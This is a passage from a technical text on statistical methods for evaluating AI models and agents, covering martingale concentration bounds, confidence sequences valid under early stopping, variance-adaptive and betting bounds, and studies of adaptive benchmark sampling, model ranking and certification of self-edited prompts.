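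The first experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Asiaee simplified its 512-unit second hidden layer in four ways, including removing units at random and removing those whose activity varied least. Each trial swapped some internal values between the runs for two images, then recorded whether the network and its simplified version still gave the same answer. Fidelity is the probability that they do. When each value had a 50% chance of being swapped, the best version in the main comparison reached an estimated fidelity of only 0.69.

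When the chance was 10%, the version that kept the 256 most variable units reached a fidelity of 0.99. Showing with 95% confidence that its fidelity was at least 0.90 took 1,141 runs with the Hoeffding-type bound and 64 with a betting method that adapts to the variance of the scores. This comparison doesn't test adaptive sampling, because both methods drew their trials from the target distribution. Both counts also include the extra runs needed to allow for checking after every run. If an evaluator fixed the number of runs beforehand and observed a fidelity of 0.99, the ordinary Azuma-Hoeffding interval would need about 230 runs to exclude values below 0.90. Even the full network, compared with itself, took 889 runs with the Hoeffding-type bound and 64 with the betting method.

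For the adaptive runs, Asiaee set α to 0.3 and favoured the units with the largest outgoing connections. The betting method then needed 131 runs instead of 64 to support the same claim about the same simplified network. In a separate comparison with three repetitions per setting, the median rose from 64 runs for α = 0 to 121 for α = 0.3 and 255 for α = 0.7.

The second experiment tested explanations of GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified attention heads, small components of the model, that seem to produce this behaviour. Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored the activity of the chosen heads from a run on the original prompt, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name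 returned. The score is graded, with 0 for no recovery and 1 for full recovery.

Sets of 3 to 13 heads recovered 96% to 97% on average. After 2,000 runs, the half-width was about 0.070 with the Hoeffding-type bound and 0.005 with betting. For the set of 13 heads, showing a recovery of at least 90% took 1,875 runs with the Hoeffding-type bound and 102 with betting. Nearly all the scores must have been close to 1 for betting to do so well, and the Hoeffding-type bound is no narrower when they are. These trials came from the target distribution, so only the MNIST experiment tested the weights.

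Asiaee checked coverage on MNIST with 500 repetitions of each configuration, under ordinary sampling, adaptive sampling with α = 0.3, and a protocol that checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The Hoeffding-type intervals contained the true value every time. The lowest coverage for betting was 0.930 for the 90% intervals, under the stopping protocol, and 0.966 for the 95% intervals, so both stayed above their nominal levels.

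### Predictions from earlier models

Developers often test a new model on questions that many earlier models have already answered. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* uses those results to predict the new model's chance of success on each question, and updates the predictions after each answer. Let p̂_i be the current prediction for question i. If all questions count equally, the estimate from one trial is

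Φ_t = (average of p̂_1, …, p̂_N) + w_t (X_t − p̂_{I_t}).

The first part of Φ_t is the predicted accuracy, and the second is a weighted prediction error. By the argument above, the conditional mean of the second part is the true accuracy minus the predicted accuracy, so the conditional mean of Φ_t is the true accuracy. This holds however bad the predictions are, provided they depend only on the history. Good predictions reduce the variance by making the errors small. Setting every prediction to 1 has the same effect as scoring failures instead of successes, and it removes the extra noise from the previous example.

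The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality gives intervals too wide to be useful here. With the paper's default setting, only 5% of the sampling probability is spread uniformly, so a weight can be as large as 20. Prediction errors lie between −1 and 1, so the estimates can span an interval of length 40. For 1,200 questions the half-width is 40 × √((ln 40)/2,400), or 1.57, which is larger than the full range of accuracy from 0 to 1. The paper uses a large-sample approximation instead. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, 1,500 adaptively chosen questions gave intervals as narrow as about 7,500 uniformly chosen ones. Coverage stayed near 95% across 2,200 test models.

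The weights have to match the way the evaluator actually draws. In one variant, the researchers stopped repeating questions by setting the probability of each used question to zero and rescaling the rest, but left the formula for the estimate unchanged. The estimates were no longer centred on the true accuracy, and coverage fell well below 95% for larger samples. A valid alternative is to treat the used questions as known. If q̃_t is the distribution over the remaining questions, then

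(sum of the scores so far + X_t/q̃_t(I_t)) / N

has conditional mean μ, because the second term has the total score of the remaining questions as its conditional mean.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the same one-step estimate and predictions but want intervals that remain valid when the evaluator checks after every question. They compared four rules for choosing questions:

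- uniform sampling
- a growth rule, which favours questions expected to provide the most evidence against the two ends of the current interval
- a mixture of the growth rule, uniform sampling and questions that improve the predictions, with shares that follow a fixed schedule
- a similar mixture whose shares depend on the results so far

The researchers tested the rules on five simulated models and 500 questions, using data from MMLU-Pro. One simulated model resembled the earlier models, with an average success probability of 25%. Two had similar strengths and weaknesses but averages of 16% and 94%. The fourth tended to fail different questions, and the fifth had success probabilities that they set by hand. For each rule, they counted the questions needed to shrink the interval to a given width.

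No rule was best for all five. Uniform sampling combined with betting was competitive throughout and sometimes beat the adaptive rules. In a separate experiment with betting, the growth rule did much worse than uniform sampling even though the researchers gave the methods the true success probabilities. They attribute this to questions with very small sampling probabilities, which could produce enormous weights, so a valid betting method has to bet cautiously on every trial. If h is the smallest sampling probability, their approximate bound on the width after t questions contains the factor 1/√(tNh). Uniform sampling has the largest possible h, which is 1/N. With 5% uniform sampling, the guaranteed h is 20 times smaller and the factor is about 4.5 times larger.

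These results are preliminary. Each setting had only 16 runs, so a single miss lowers the measured coverage from 100% to 94%. The program also checked a finite grid of candidate accuracies, and Hsu and Shekhar note that this shortcut does not always give a valid confidence sequence.

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, found something similar in a related problem, where data points arrive in a fixed order and the evaluator decides whether to obtain each true label. On three real datasets and one synthetic one, labelling every point with the same probability gave intervals about as narrow as, and often narrower than, those from a rule that gave half its weight to the prediction model's uncertainty.

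The fivefold saving on MMLU-Pro is consistent with these findings. The uniform sampling in that comparison did not use predictions, so some of the saving comes from the predictions rather than the choice of questions. Hsu and Shekhar, by contrast, gave uniform sampling the same predictions as the other methods.

The effect of predictions can be separated from the effect of choosing questions in the hand-set example, where the success probability is 0.9 for 80% of the questions, 0.7 for 15% and 0.1 for 5%. Without predictions, a uniformly drawn score has variance 0.141. Perfect knowledge of the success probabilities reduces this to 0.108. Adding the best sampling rule, which draws each question in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), reduces it only to 0.105. Choosing questions well therefore reduces the number of trials needed by about 3%, and imperfect predictions or large weights can easily increase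 it by more than that. The reduction is larger when questions differ more in how predictable their answers are. If 80% of the answers were certain and the rest were coin flips, the same rule would give a fifth of the variance of uniform sampling with predictions.

### Finding failures and narrowing an interval

An evaluator needs only one failure to show that an agent can fail, and the weight of that failure doesn't matter. In the deletion-task example, sampling with α = 0.3 raises the chance of a failure on each trial from 4.8% to 12.4%, so the expected wait for the first one falls from 21 trials to 8. Even if the evaluator guesses wrong about which tasks are likely to produce failures, the chance of a failure is at least 0.7 times its ordinary value, because at least 70% of the trials still come from the target distribution.

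An upper limit on the failure rate has to allow for failures on tasks that the adaptive share never selects. Suppose 1,000 trials with α = 0.3 produce no failures. The limit of 0.30% from the earlier no-failure argument applies to the average failure probability on the trials actually run. If all the agent's failures are on tasks the adaptive share never selects, that average is only 0.7 times the failure rate in the target population, so the evaluator can claim only that the target rate is below 0.43%. Running just the 700 trials from the target distribution would give the same limit, so in the worst case the 300 adaptive trials do not lower it.

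Asiaee compared the two goals directly, with five repetitions of each test. The first test had to show that a simplified network with a fidelity of about 0.55 was below 0.70. The second had to show that a simplified network with a fidelity of about 0.92 was at least 0.90. The third rule in the table re-estimated, after every 100 runs, which units were most often involved in disagreements.

| Sampling rule | Median runs to show fidelity below 0.70 | Median runs to show fidelity of at least 0.90 |
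| --- | --- | --- |
| Target distribution only | 88 | 1,217 |
| Fixed preference for some units | 201 | 1,708 |
| Preference updated from failures | 118 | 3,800 |

Asiaee concludes that adaptive sampling helps with finding failures and hurts certification. The medians fit the claim about certification well. The evidence that adaptive sampling helps with finding failures is weaker, since the target distribution also had the lowest median in the first test, although the updated rule was faster in three of the five repetitions. That test also measured how quickly each rule led to a proof that the average was low, which again requires an interval, rather than how quickly it found failures. With a fidelity of 0.55, nearly half of the trials fail, so searching for failures gains little.

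An evaluator who wants both a failure search and an Azuma-Hoeffding interval can get a narrower interval by using separate trials for each. For example, they could reserve 700 of 1,000 trials in advance for items from the target distribution and use the other 300 to search for failures in any way they like, with every trial in a fresh session. The unweighted average of the 700 has a half-width of 0.051, compared with 0.061 for the weighted average of all 1,000. In general, if a fraction α of the trials goes to the search, separating the trials multiplies the ordinary half-width by √(1/(1 − α)), while weighting multiplies it by 1/(1 − α), which is always larger. Weighting is worthwhile only with a bound that takes advantage of the lower variance.

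## Checking results before the test ends

Running an agent on 5,000 tasks can take days, so evaluators like to check the scores as they come in and stop once the answer looks clear. Suppose an agent must succeed on more than 70% of tasks. The evaluator recomputes the ordinary 95% confidence interval after every trial and passes the agent as soon as the whole interval lies above 0.70. An agent whose success probability is exactly 0.70 should not pass, but every check is another chance to pass it by mistake, and one mistaken check is enough to end the test.

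The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality limits the probability of a miss at each trial count separately. The probability of a miss at one or more trial counts is larger, because different runs miss at different times. For fair coin flips, the 95% interval after any fixed number of trials excludes the true rate of 0.5 in less than 1% of runs. But if the evaluator checks the interval after every trial from 100 to 5,000, at least one interval misses in roughly 10% of runs.

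Repeated checks cause more errors in methods with less slack. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies that compared two groups with no real difference between them. The simulated researcher checked the data up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, where the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists. This procedure produced a false positive in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for a method designed for repeated checks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the error rate can reach 100% if there is no limit on the number of observations.

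*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that nobody can enforce a ban on checking results early, and recommends methods that allow for early checks. For bounded scores, the proof of the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality already contains most of what such a method requires.

### A bound on the running maximum

Fix λ > 0 and let

L_t = exp(λM_t − λ²(c_1² + … + c_t²)/8).

Like the process used earlier for weighted scores, this is a supermartingale that starts at 1, and it never becomes negative. The earlier proof in effect applied Markov's inequality to L_n for a single n. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the same bound covers every trial at once:

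P(L_t ≥ b for some t) ≤ 1/b.

The proof freezes the process at the first trial where it reaches b. The frozen process is still a supermartingale, because once it stops changing, its expected next value equals its current value. Its mean after n trials is therefore at most 1. The frozen process is at least b after n trials exactly when the original process has reached b by then, so by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most 1/b. This bound is the same for every n, so it also holds for a test that never ends. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives this short proof. Many authors credit Ville's inequality to Joseph Doob, although Doob acknowledged that Ville proved it first.

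Now choose a horizon of N trials and let V = c_1² + … + c_N². If M_t reaches a at any trial up to N, then L_t is at least exp(λa − λ²V/8) at that trial, because the sum of squares so far cannot exceed V. Ville's inequality with λ = 4a/V gives

P(M_t ≥ a for some t ≤ N) ≤ exp(−2a²/V).

This is the same bound that Azuma-Hoeffding gives for the final total alone, so covering all the earlier totals doesn't loosen it. Hoeffding raised the possibility of such a bound in 1963, according to *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018).

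For 5,000 scores and δ = 0.05, the running total stays within 96 of zero throughout the test with probability at least 95%. The half-width after t trials is 96/t, which at trial 5,000 is 0.019, the same as for a fixed count. But at trial 1,000 it is 0.096, more than twice the fixed-count value of 0.043, and at trial 200 it is 0.48. An evaluator could use this bound to stop early only if the result were overwhelming.

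Part of this loss is avoidable. The last step replaced the sum of squares up to trial t with the larger sum up to the horizon. Without that replacement, Ville's inequality, applied to each tail with error probability δ/2, shows that for scores

|M_t| < ln(2/δ)/λ + λt/8 for all t

with probability at least 1 − δ. The right-hand side is a straight line in t. With the same λ as before, it starts at 48 and reaches 96 at trial 5,000, so the half-width at trial 1,000 falls from 0.096 to 0.058 while the half-width at the horizon stays the same. David Blackwell published a line of this kind in 1997, for differences between −1 and 1. The line also remains valid after trial 5,000, but it keeps rising in proportion to t, so the half-width never falls below 0.0096.

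### Spending the error probability

A different repair needs no supermartingale and no horizon. The evaluator gives each trial count n its own error probability δ_n, chosen so that all of them add up to δ. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, one choice is

δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²).

The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, and therefore at most δ. Putting δ_n into the ordinary formula gives the half-width

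√(ln(π²n²/(3δ)) / (2n)).

These intervals form a confidence sequence, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its target. After 5,000 trials the half-width is 0.046, compared with 0.019 for an interval computed at a trial count fixed in advance. Narrowing the half-width to 0.019 would take several times as many trials.

The rule gives wider bounds than necessary because it counts misses at trials 4,999 and 5,000 separately, although the two averages are almost identical and the misses nearly always occur together. An evaluator who plans only ten checks, one every 500 trials, can give each an error probability of 0.005, which reduces the half-width at trial 5,000 to 0.024. Group-sequential methods, common in clinical trials, narrow the bounds further by calculating how much the misses at the planned checks overlap. They need either an exact distribution for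 the scores or a normal approximation, and they don't allow unplanned checks.

### Mixture and stitched boundaries

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, combine the advantages of both repairs. They bound the average conditional mean of the first t trials, and they require neither independence nor a common mean. They start from the straight lines above. Each λ gives a line that is tight near one trial count and loose elsewhere, so they combine many lines into a curve.

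The mixture method averages L_t over many values of λ. An average of supermartingales that start at 1 is again a supermartingale that starts at 1, so Ville's inequality applies to it directly. If the weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ, the average for scores works out to

√(ρ/(ρ + t/4)) × exp(M_t² / (2(ρ + t/4))).

Requiring this to stay below 1/δ gives

|M_t| < √((t/4 + ρ) × ln((t/4 + ρ)/(δ²ρ))).

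Positive and negative λ have equal weight, so the boundary covers both tails. The evaluator chooses ρ before the test. Setting ρ to 30 makes the boundary tightest around trial 1,000, relative to the usual spread of the running total. A poor choice of ρ widens the boundary only modestly. At 100 times the trial count it was tuned for, the boundary is about 20% wider than the best one of this type.

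The stitching method instead divides the test into epochs that double in length, such as trials 1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on. It uses one line in each epoch and spreads the error probability over the epochs. The first 5,000 trials fall into only 13 epochs, so the evaluator pays for 13 lines instead of 5,000 separate intervals. After smoothing, one version for scores has the half-width

0.85 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / t).

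The table compares all these methods at δ = 0.05. Only the first row loses its guarantee when the evaluator checks repeatedly.

| Half-width after | 200 trials | 1,000 trials | 5,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed count, one check | 0.096 | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.0043 |
| Running maximum, horizon 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.096 | 0.019 | none |
| Straight line, tuned to 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.058 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
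| Error spending, every trial | 0.19 | 0.095 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| Stitched | 0.14 | 0.065 | 0.030 | 0.0068 |
| Mixture, ρ = 30 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.0056 |

The mixture boundary allows a check after every trial, yet at trials 1,000 and 5,000 it gives a narrower interval than the method with ten planned checks. It takes about 6,900 trials to reach the half-width that a test with a fixed number of trials reaches at 5,000, but the evaluator can often stop much sooner. If the agent's success probability is 0.80 and the requirement is 0.70, the lower end of the mixture interval typically rises above 0.70 after about 260 trials.

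Some widening is unavoidable. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the running total for fair coin flips repeatedly comes close to √(t ln ln t / 2). A boundary that eventually stays below this curve by a constant factor is therefore certain to be crossed, so no confidence sequence centred on the average score can shrink faster than √(ln ln t / (2t)) in the long run. Azuma's 1967 theorem on the long-run growth of martingales contains the same ln ln term. The fixed-count interval is also certain to miss the true value at some point in an endless test, but ln ln t grows so slowly that this could take more than 10^17 trials.

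The stitched half-width shrinks at the best possible rate and is eventually about 1.2 times the limit. The mixture half-width has ln t in place of ln ln t, so it eventually becomes wider than the stitched one, but with the two formulas above this happens only after about 100 million trials. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend mixtures for most practical work and the stitched formula mainly where a simple closed form is essential. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the data, the mixture boundary cannot be lowered everywhere without raising the error probability.

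### What the evaluator may do with a confidence sequence

Because all the intervals hold at once, the evaluator can stop for any reason, resume later, or look back over the finished test and report whichever interval they like best. Howard and colleagues show that a guarantee for every trial at once is equivalent to a guarantee at any randomly chosen trial, even one chosen in hindsight.

Early stopping still biases the average score. Suppose someone flips a fair coin once, stops if it lands heads, and otherwise flips it a second time. The share of heads is 1 with probability 0.5, 0.5 with probability 0.25, and 0 with probability 0.25, so its expected value is 0.625, above the coin's true rate of 0.5. The running total M_t has mean zero when the flipping stops, but dividing it by a number of trials that depends on the results introduces the bias. An evaluator who stops early should therefore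 report the interval and the stopping rule along with the average.

If the conditional mean is fixed at p, all the intervals have the same target, and the evaluator can keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit seen so far. This never widens the interval. If the conditional mean varies, an interval from trial 500 may correctly exclude the average conditional mean at trial 5,000, and the interval between those two limits can become empty. An empty interval is evidence that the mean is changing, but it gives the evaluator no estimate, so Howard and colleagues advise using the current interval when the target may drift.

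### Ranking models with selective queries

Evaluation methods that permit stopping at any time became common in 2026. Asiaee's tests of simplified networks and Hsu and Shekhar's comparison of question-choosing rules both allow this for estimates of a single average. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, apply the idea to rankings. Their method, PACE, finds the best K of M models without ordering the models within the top K or within the rest.

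With 15 models and K = 5, there are 3,003 possible top groups. For each group, PACE keeps a number that starts at 1 and tracks the evidence against that group. After each question, it multiplies this number by 1 + λ_t z_t, where λ_t is between 0 and 1/2 and z_t is a weighted average score of the models outside the group minus a weighted average score of the models inside it. PACE sets λ_t and the weights from earlier questions, and puts most weight on comparisons where the group seems wrong. For example, if models A, B and C have averaged 0.80, 0.51 and 0.49, PACE tests the group {A, C} on the next question mainly by comparing B with C, because B has the higher average so far.

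If a proposed group is the best one, z_t has a conditional mean of at most zero, so the group's account is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this account ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. PACE eliminates groups whose accounts reach 20 and returns the last one left. PACE can return a wrong group only if it eliminates the right one, so it doesn't have to divide the 5% among the 3,003 accounts.

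The selective version of PACE sends most questions only to models whose place is still undecided, and occasionally sends one to every model to refresh its estimates. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, choosing the top 5 of 15 models took an average of 330 questions, or 4,950 model queries, when every model answered every question. The selective version needed 1,576 queries. RankCS, another method with an error guarantee at any stopping time, needed 2,451, even though it dropped models once their place was settled. Across six benchmarks, selective PACE used 35.5% to 38.4% fewer queries than RankCS.

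Near-ties still take many questions to resolve. Among the 20 highest-scoring models on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the fifth led the sixth by six items, a gap of 0.0006. PACE took an average of 2.14 million questions to identify the top five. The benchmark has only about 10,000 items, and the recorded scores do not change, so asking every item once would have determined the ranking with certainty. PACE needed so many questions because it drew items with replacement, which makes sense when the benchmark represents a much larger population of questions. Kuang and Xia prove that, for an exact tie, any procedure with a 5% error guarantee of this kind stops with probability at most 10%.

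Kuang and Xia assume that each question's set of model scores is drawn independently from the same distribution, but they allow the scores within a set to depend on each other in any way. The error guarantee still holds when questions are dependent if, given any history, every model in the true top group has an expected score on the next question at least as high as every model outside it. The proof that PACE eventually stops relies more heavily on independence. Agents that carry files or notes between questions could violate even the weaker condition. Kuang and Xia leave question distributions that shift over time as an open problem.

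*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption, that each case is a fresh draw from the same distribution, in choosing between customer-service configurations. A language model scores every transcript, at perhaps $0.01 each, and people audit some of them, at perhaps $0.20 each. The model may be biased towards some configurations, so collecting more of its scores cannot settle which configuration is better. The estimate therefore adds a correction from the audits, which divides each audited error by the probability of that audit, just as weights correct for unevenly drawn test items. Under the fresh-draw assumption, the confidence sequences allow both adaptive audits and early stopping.

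### Certifying self-improving programs

In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) obtain their guarantee without assuming anything about how scores on different tasks are related. They study programs that repeatedly propose edited versions of themselves. In each round, an evaluator compares several of these candidates with the current version (the parent) and keeps at most one candidate. Testing every candidate on every task takes many runs, but picking a winner from a few tasks is unreliable.

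BranchCert treats the complete table of pass/fail scores as fixed but mostly unseen. It shuffles the tasks once per round and reads every candidate's scores in that order, so each parent score can be used in every comparison. This is sampling without replacement, so each hypothetical total difference between a candidate and the parent implies a conditional mean for the next difference. BranchCert builds a supermartingale for each hypothetical total and uses Ville's inequality to rule out totals that fit the data badly. It stops when it can accept a candidate or conclude that none is good enough. If its budget runs out first, it keeps the parent.

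A program may go through any number of rounds, and each could end in a wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues apply the error-spending rule above to rounds instead of trials, giving round r an error probability of 6 × 0.05/(π²r²). The first round gets 3.0% and the eighth 0.05%. These probabilities add up to at most 5%, which limits the chance of any wrong verdict even when the rounds depend on one another. They do here, because each verdict determines the next parent and so the next candidates.

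In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. The experiment had six chains of eight rounds, with eight candidate prompts per round. To qualify, a candidate had to gain at least 2 percentage points on 1,500 maths tasks and lose no more than 2 on 1,500 general-knowledge tasks. The full table for one round had 27,000 scores. BranchCert read 23.2% of the table on average, or 19.4% when it also used results from earlier rounds to predict the new scores. Wang and colleagues replayed each of the 48 rounds with eight task orders and found no wrong verdict. A rule that accepted the first candidate to beat the parent on three maths tasks, with no loss on a small general-knowledge sample, chose an unqualified candidate in 57.8% of replays.

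The guarantee depends entirely on the random order. In a separate test on public benchmark results, BranchCert made wrong decisions in 0.5% of runs with a random order and 20.8% with a fixed one. Scores can be related across tasks and candidates in any way, but no score may depend on when the evaluator reads it. An agent that uses what it learned from one task on the next breaks this condition, unless the evaluator resets the agent before each task.

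The verdict also applies only to the scores in that table. When Wang and colleagues reran one round, about 6% of the scores changed, even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's answers. So a candidate that barely passes in one run might fail in another. To see whether the accepted edits helped on other tasks, they tested the first and last prompt of each chain on 500 new maths tasks. The last prompts scored 4.9 points higher on average, with a standard error of 1.9 over the six chains, and nearly half of the total gain came from one chain.

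## Tighter bounds from small variance

An agent that fails on 1% of trials produces much steadier scores than a fair coin. If a failure scores 1 and a success scores 0, each of the agent's scores has variance 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of the coin's 0.25. Over 1,000 trials, the standard deviation of the average is 0.003 for the agent and 0.016 for the coin. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality gives both the same one-sided margin of 0.039 at δ = 0.05, because Hoeffding's lemma uses only the range of each score and its bound must hold for the largest variance possible in that range.

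### Freedman's inequality

David Freedman published a martingale bound that uses the variance in 1975. Tropp (2011), in *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*, states it in this form:

P(M_t ≥ a and V_t ≤ v for some t) ≤ exp(−a² / (2(v + ba/3))).

As before, M_t is the running total of martingale differences and a is the deviation. b is an upper limit on every difference, so b = 1 always works for scores. V_t is the sum of the conditional variances of the first t scores. It can depend on the history, as in the graded sequence where the variance was 0 after a score of 1 and 1/4 otherwise. The evaluator chooses v, an upper limit on V_t, before the test.

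When a is small compared with v/b, the exponent is close to −a²/(2v), as for a normal distribution with variance v. For larger a, the term ba/3 dominates and the bound shrinks more slowly, because a few rare but large differences could produce a total that large.

The proof departs from the Azuma-Hoeffding proof at the bound on a single factor e^(λD_t). Take b = 1. The function (e^x − 1 − x)/x² increases with x, so for any D ≤ 1 and λ > 0

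e^(λD) ≤ 1 + λD + (e^λ − 1 − λ)D².

When one takes the conditional mean, the middle term vanishes. Since 1 + y ≤ e^y, it follows that

E[e^(λD_t) | F_{t−1}] ≤ exp((e^λ − 1 − λ)σ_t²),

where σ_t² is the conditional variance. For the agent with a 1% failure rate and λ = 0.63, the exponent is 0.0025. Hoeffding's lemma gives λ²/8, or 0.050, which is 20 times as large.

This new bound varies with the history, so it can't come outside the expectation as a constant. Instead it becomes part of the process

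L_t = exp(λM_t − (e^λ − 1 − λ)V_t),

which is a supermartingale that starts at 1. Whenever M_t ≥ a and V_t ≤ v, L_t is at least exp(λa − (e^λ − 1 − λ)v), and Ville's inequality limits the probability that this ever happens. The best choice, λ = ln(1 + a/v), gives the bound exp(−v h(a/v)) with h(u) = (1 + u)ln(1 + u) − u. The simpler formula above follows because h(u) is at least u²/(2(1 + u/3)). *Large Deviations Inequalities for Unequal Probability Sampling Without Replacement* (2024) notes that this simpler formula slightly improves on the one in Freedman's paper.

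### Testing a claimed failure rate of 1%

Suppose a developer claims that an agent's failure probability never exceeds 1%, whatever has happened earlier in the session. Under this claim, m_t is at most 0.01, so the variance m_t(1 − m_t) is at most 0.0099 per trial and V_t cannot exceed 9.9 over 1,000 trials. Setting Freedman's bound equal to 0.05, with v = 9.9 and b = 1, gives a = 8.8. Dividing by 1,000 gives a margin of about 0.009, compared with 0.039 from Azuma-Hoeffding, which would need about 19,500 trials for a margin that small.

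| Method | Failures in 1,000 trials that refute the claim at δ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- |
| Azuma-Hoeffding | 49 |
| Freedman | 19 |
| Exact binomial, pass/fail scores only | 16 |

If the agent in fact fails independently on 3% of trials, the evaluator refutes the claim about 99% of the time with Freedman's inequality and less than 0.1% of the time with Azuma-Hoeffding. For the earlier claim of at most 2% over 400 trials, Freedman's inequality also lowers the bound on the probability of 28 or more failures from 0.14 to about one in a million.

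The binomial threshold in the last row holds even if the failures are dependent. Each trial can be modeled as drawing a number U_t uniformly between 0 and 1 and failing when U_t < m_t. If m_t never exceeds 0.01, the number of failures is at most the number of trials with U_t < 0.01, which is binomial. This argument does not cover graded scores, such as a harm rating between 0 and 1. For sums of bounded scores, *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004) proves that the tail probability is at most a constant times that of a sum of independent two-valued variables, and extends the result to martingales.

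An evaluator can also write the margin explicitly. *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (2026), which analyses an algorithm for training neural networks, uses

a = √(2v ln(1/δ)) + (2b/3) ln(1/δ).

Fan, Grama and Liu (2011) prove a version with b/3 in place of 2b/3 in *Hoeffding's inequality for supermartingales*. This reduces the margin in the 1% example from 0.0097 to 0.0087.

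Freedman's inequality isn't always the tighter of the two. A result of Fan and colleagues implies that, for scores with a known conditional mean m below 1/2, it beats Azuma-Hoeffding when the margin is below

0.75(1 − 2m)²/(1 − m).

For m = 0.01 this is 0.73, so Freedman's inequality gives the tighter bound at any margin of practical interest. For m = 0.4 it is 0.05, and Azuma-Hoeffding is tighter at margins above that.

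### When nobody knows the variance

The inequality covers only runs in which V_t stays at or below v. Without a claim like the developer's, the only safe variance limit for general scores is 1/4 per trial. Over 1,000 trials, that limit gives a margin of 0.040, slightly worse than Azuma-Hoeffding.

Using the observed variance as v in Freedman's formula, without a correction, invalidates the guarantee. If an agent passes all 1,000 trials, the observed variance is 0, and the formula gives an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate. But an agent with a true failure rate of 0.25% has an 8% chance of passing all 1,000 trials if they are independent, so the limit would be wrong more often than the permitted 5%.

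When failures are rare, the evaluator can use the fact that a score between 0 and 1 with a small mean must also have a small variance. For λ > 0, convexity gives e^(−λx) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−λ))x for every x between 0 and 1. Multiplying such factors together as before shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

m_1 + … + m_n ≤ (λ(X_1 + … + X_n) + ln(1/δ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)).

The evaluator has to fix λ in advance. With λ = 0.7 and 10 failures in 1,000 trials, the upper confidence bound on the average failure probability is 2.0%, compared with 4.9% from Azuma-Hoeffding. Neither bound requires independent trials or a fixed mean.

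This doesn't help with scores that cluster around a value such as 0.5. Empirical Bernstein bounds do, because they estimate the variance from the scores and allow for the error in that estimate. Bernstein's inequality is the counterpart of Freedman's for independent variables. *Exponential inequalities for martingales with applications* (2015) gives a Freedman-type bound in which the observed squares D_t² replace the conditional variances, but D_t = X_t − m_t still contains the unknown conditional mean.

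Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, replace m_t inside the square with a prediction X̂_t made before the trial, such as the average of the earlier scores. For λ between 0 and 1, let g(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ. The key fact is that

exp(λ(X_t − m_t) − g(λ)(X_t − X̂_t)²)

has conditional mean at most 1. To see this, let y = X_t − X̂_t, which is at least −1. For such y, exp(λy − g(λ)y²) is at most 1 + λy. The conditional mean of 1 + λy is 1 + λ(m_t − X̂_t), which is at most exp(λ(m_t − X̂_t)). Dividing both sides by this last exponential gives the result.

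Let Q_n be the sum of the squared prediction errors (X_t − X̂_t)². Ville's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average score exceeds the average conditional mean by less than

(ln(1/δ) + g(λ)Q_n) / (λn)

after every trial. With λ = 0.5, g(λ) is 0.193. Ten failures in 1,000 trials make Q_n about 10, so the margin is (3.00 + 1.93)/500, or about 0.010. Graded scores that always fall between 0.45 and 0.55 give a margin at least as small. Poor predictions increase Q_n and widen the margin, but the guarantee still holds.

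Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also let λ change with the variance observed so far. For independent scores with the same distribution and standard deviation σ, the half-width of their two-sided interval approaches σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n), which is 2σ times the Azuma-Hoeffding half-width. Bernstein's inequality gives the same limit when σ is known, so in large samples, having to estimate σ barely widens the interval.

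### Betting against a candidate mean

In the same paper, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas develop a method that usually gives narrower intervals still. For each candidate mean m, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim that the conditional mean is m. Each score multiplies the capital:

K_t(m) = K_{t−1}(m) × (1 + λ_t(X_t − m)).

The stake λ_t is predictable. A positive stake increases the capital when the score is above m, and a negative stake increases it when the score is below m. Keeping λ_t between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m ensures that the capital never becomes negative. The evaluator rejects m once the capital reaches 1/δ, and the values of m not yet rejected form the confidence set.

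The proof of validity needs only the fixed conditional mean. If its value is p, then at the candidate m = p

E[1 + λ_t(X_t − p) | F_{t−1}] = 1 + λ_t(p − p) = 1.

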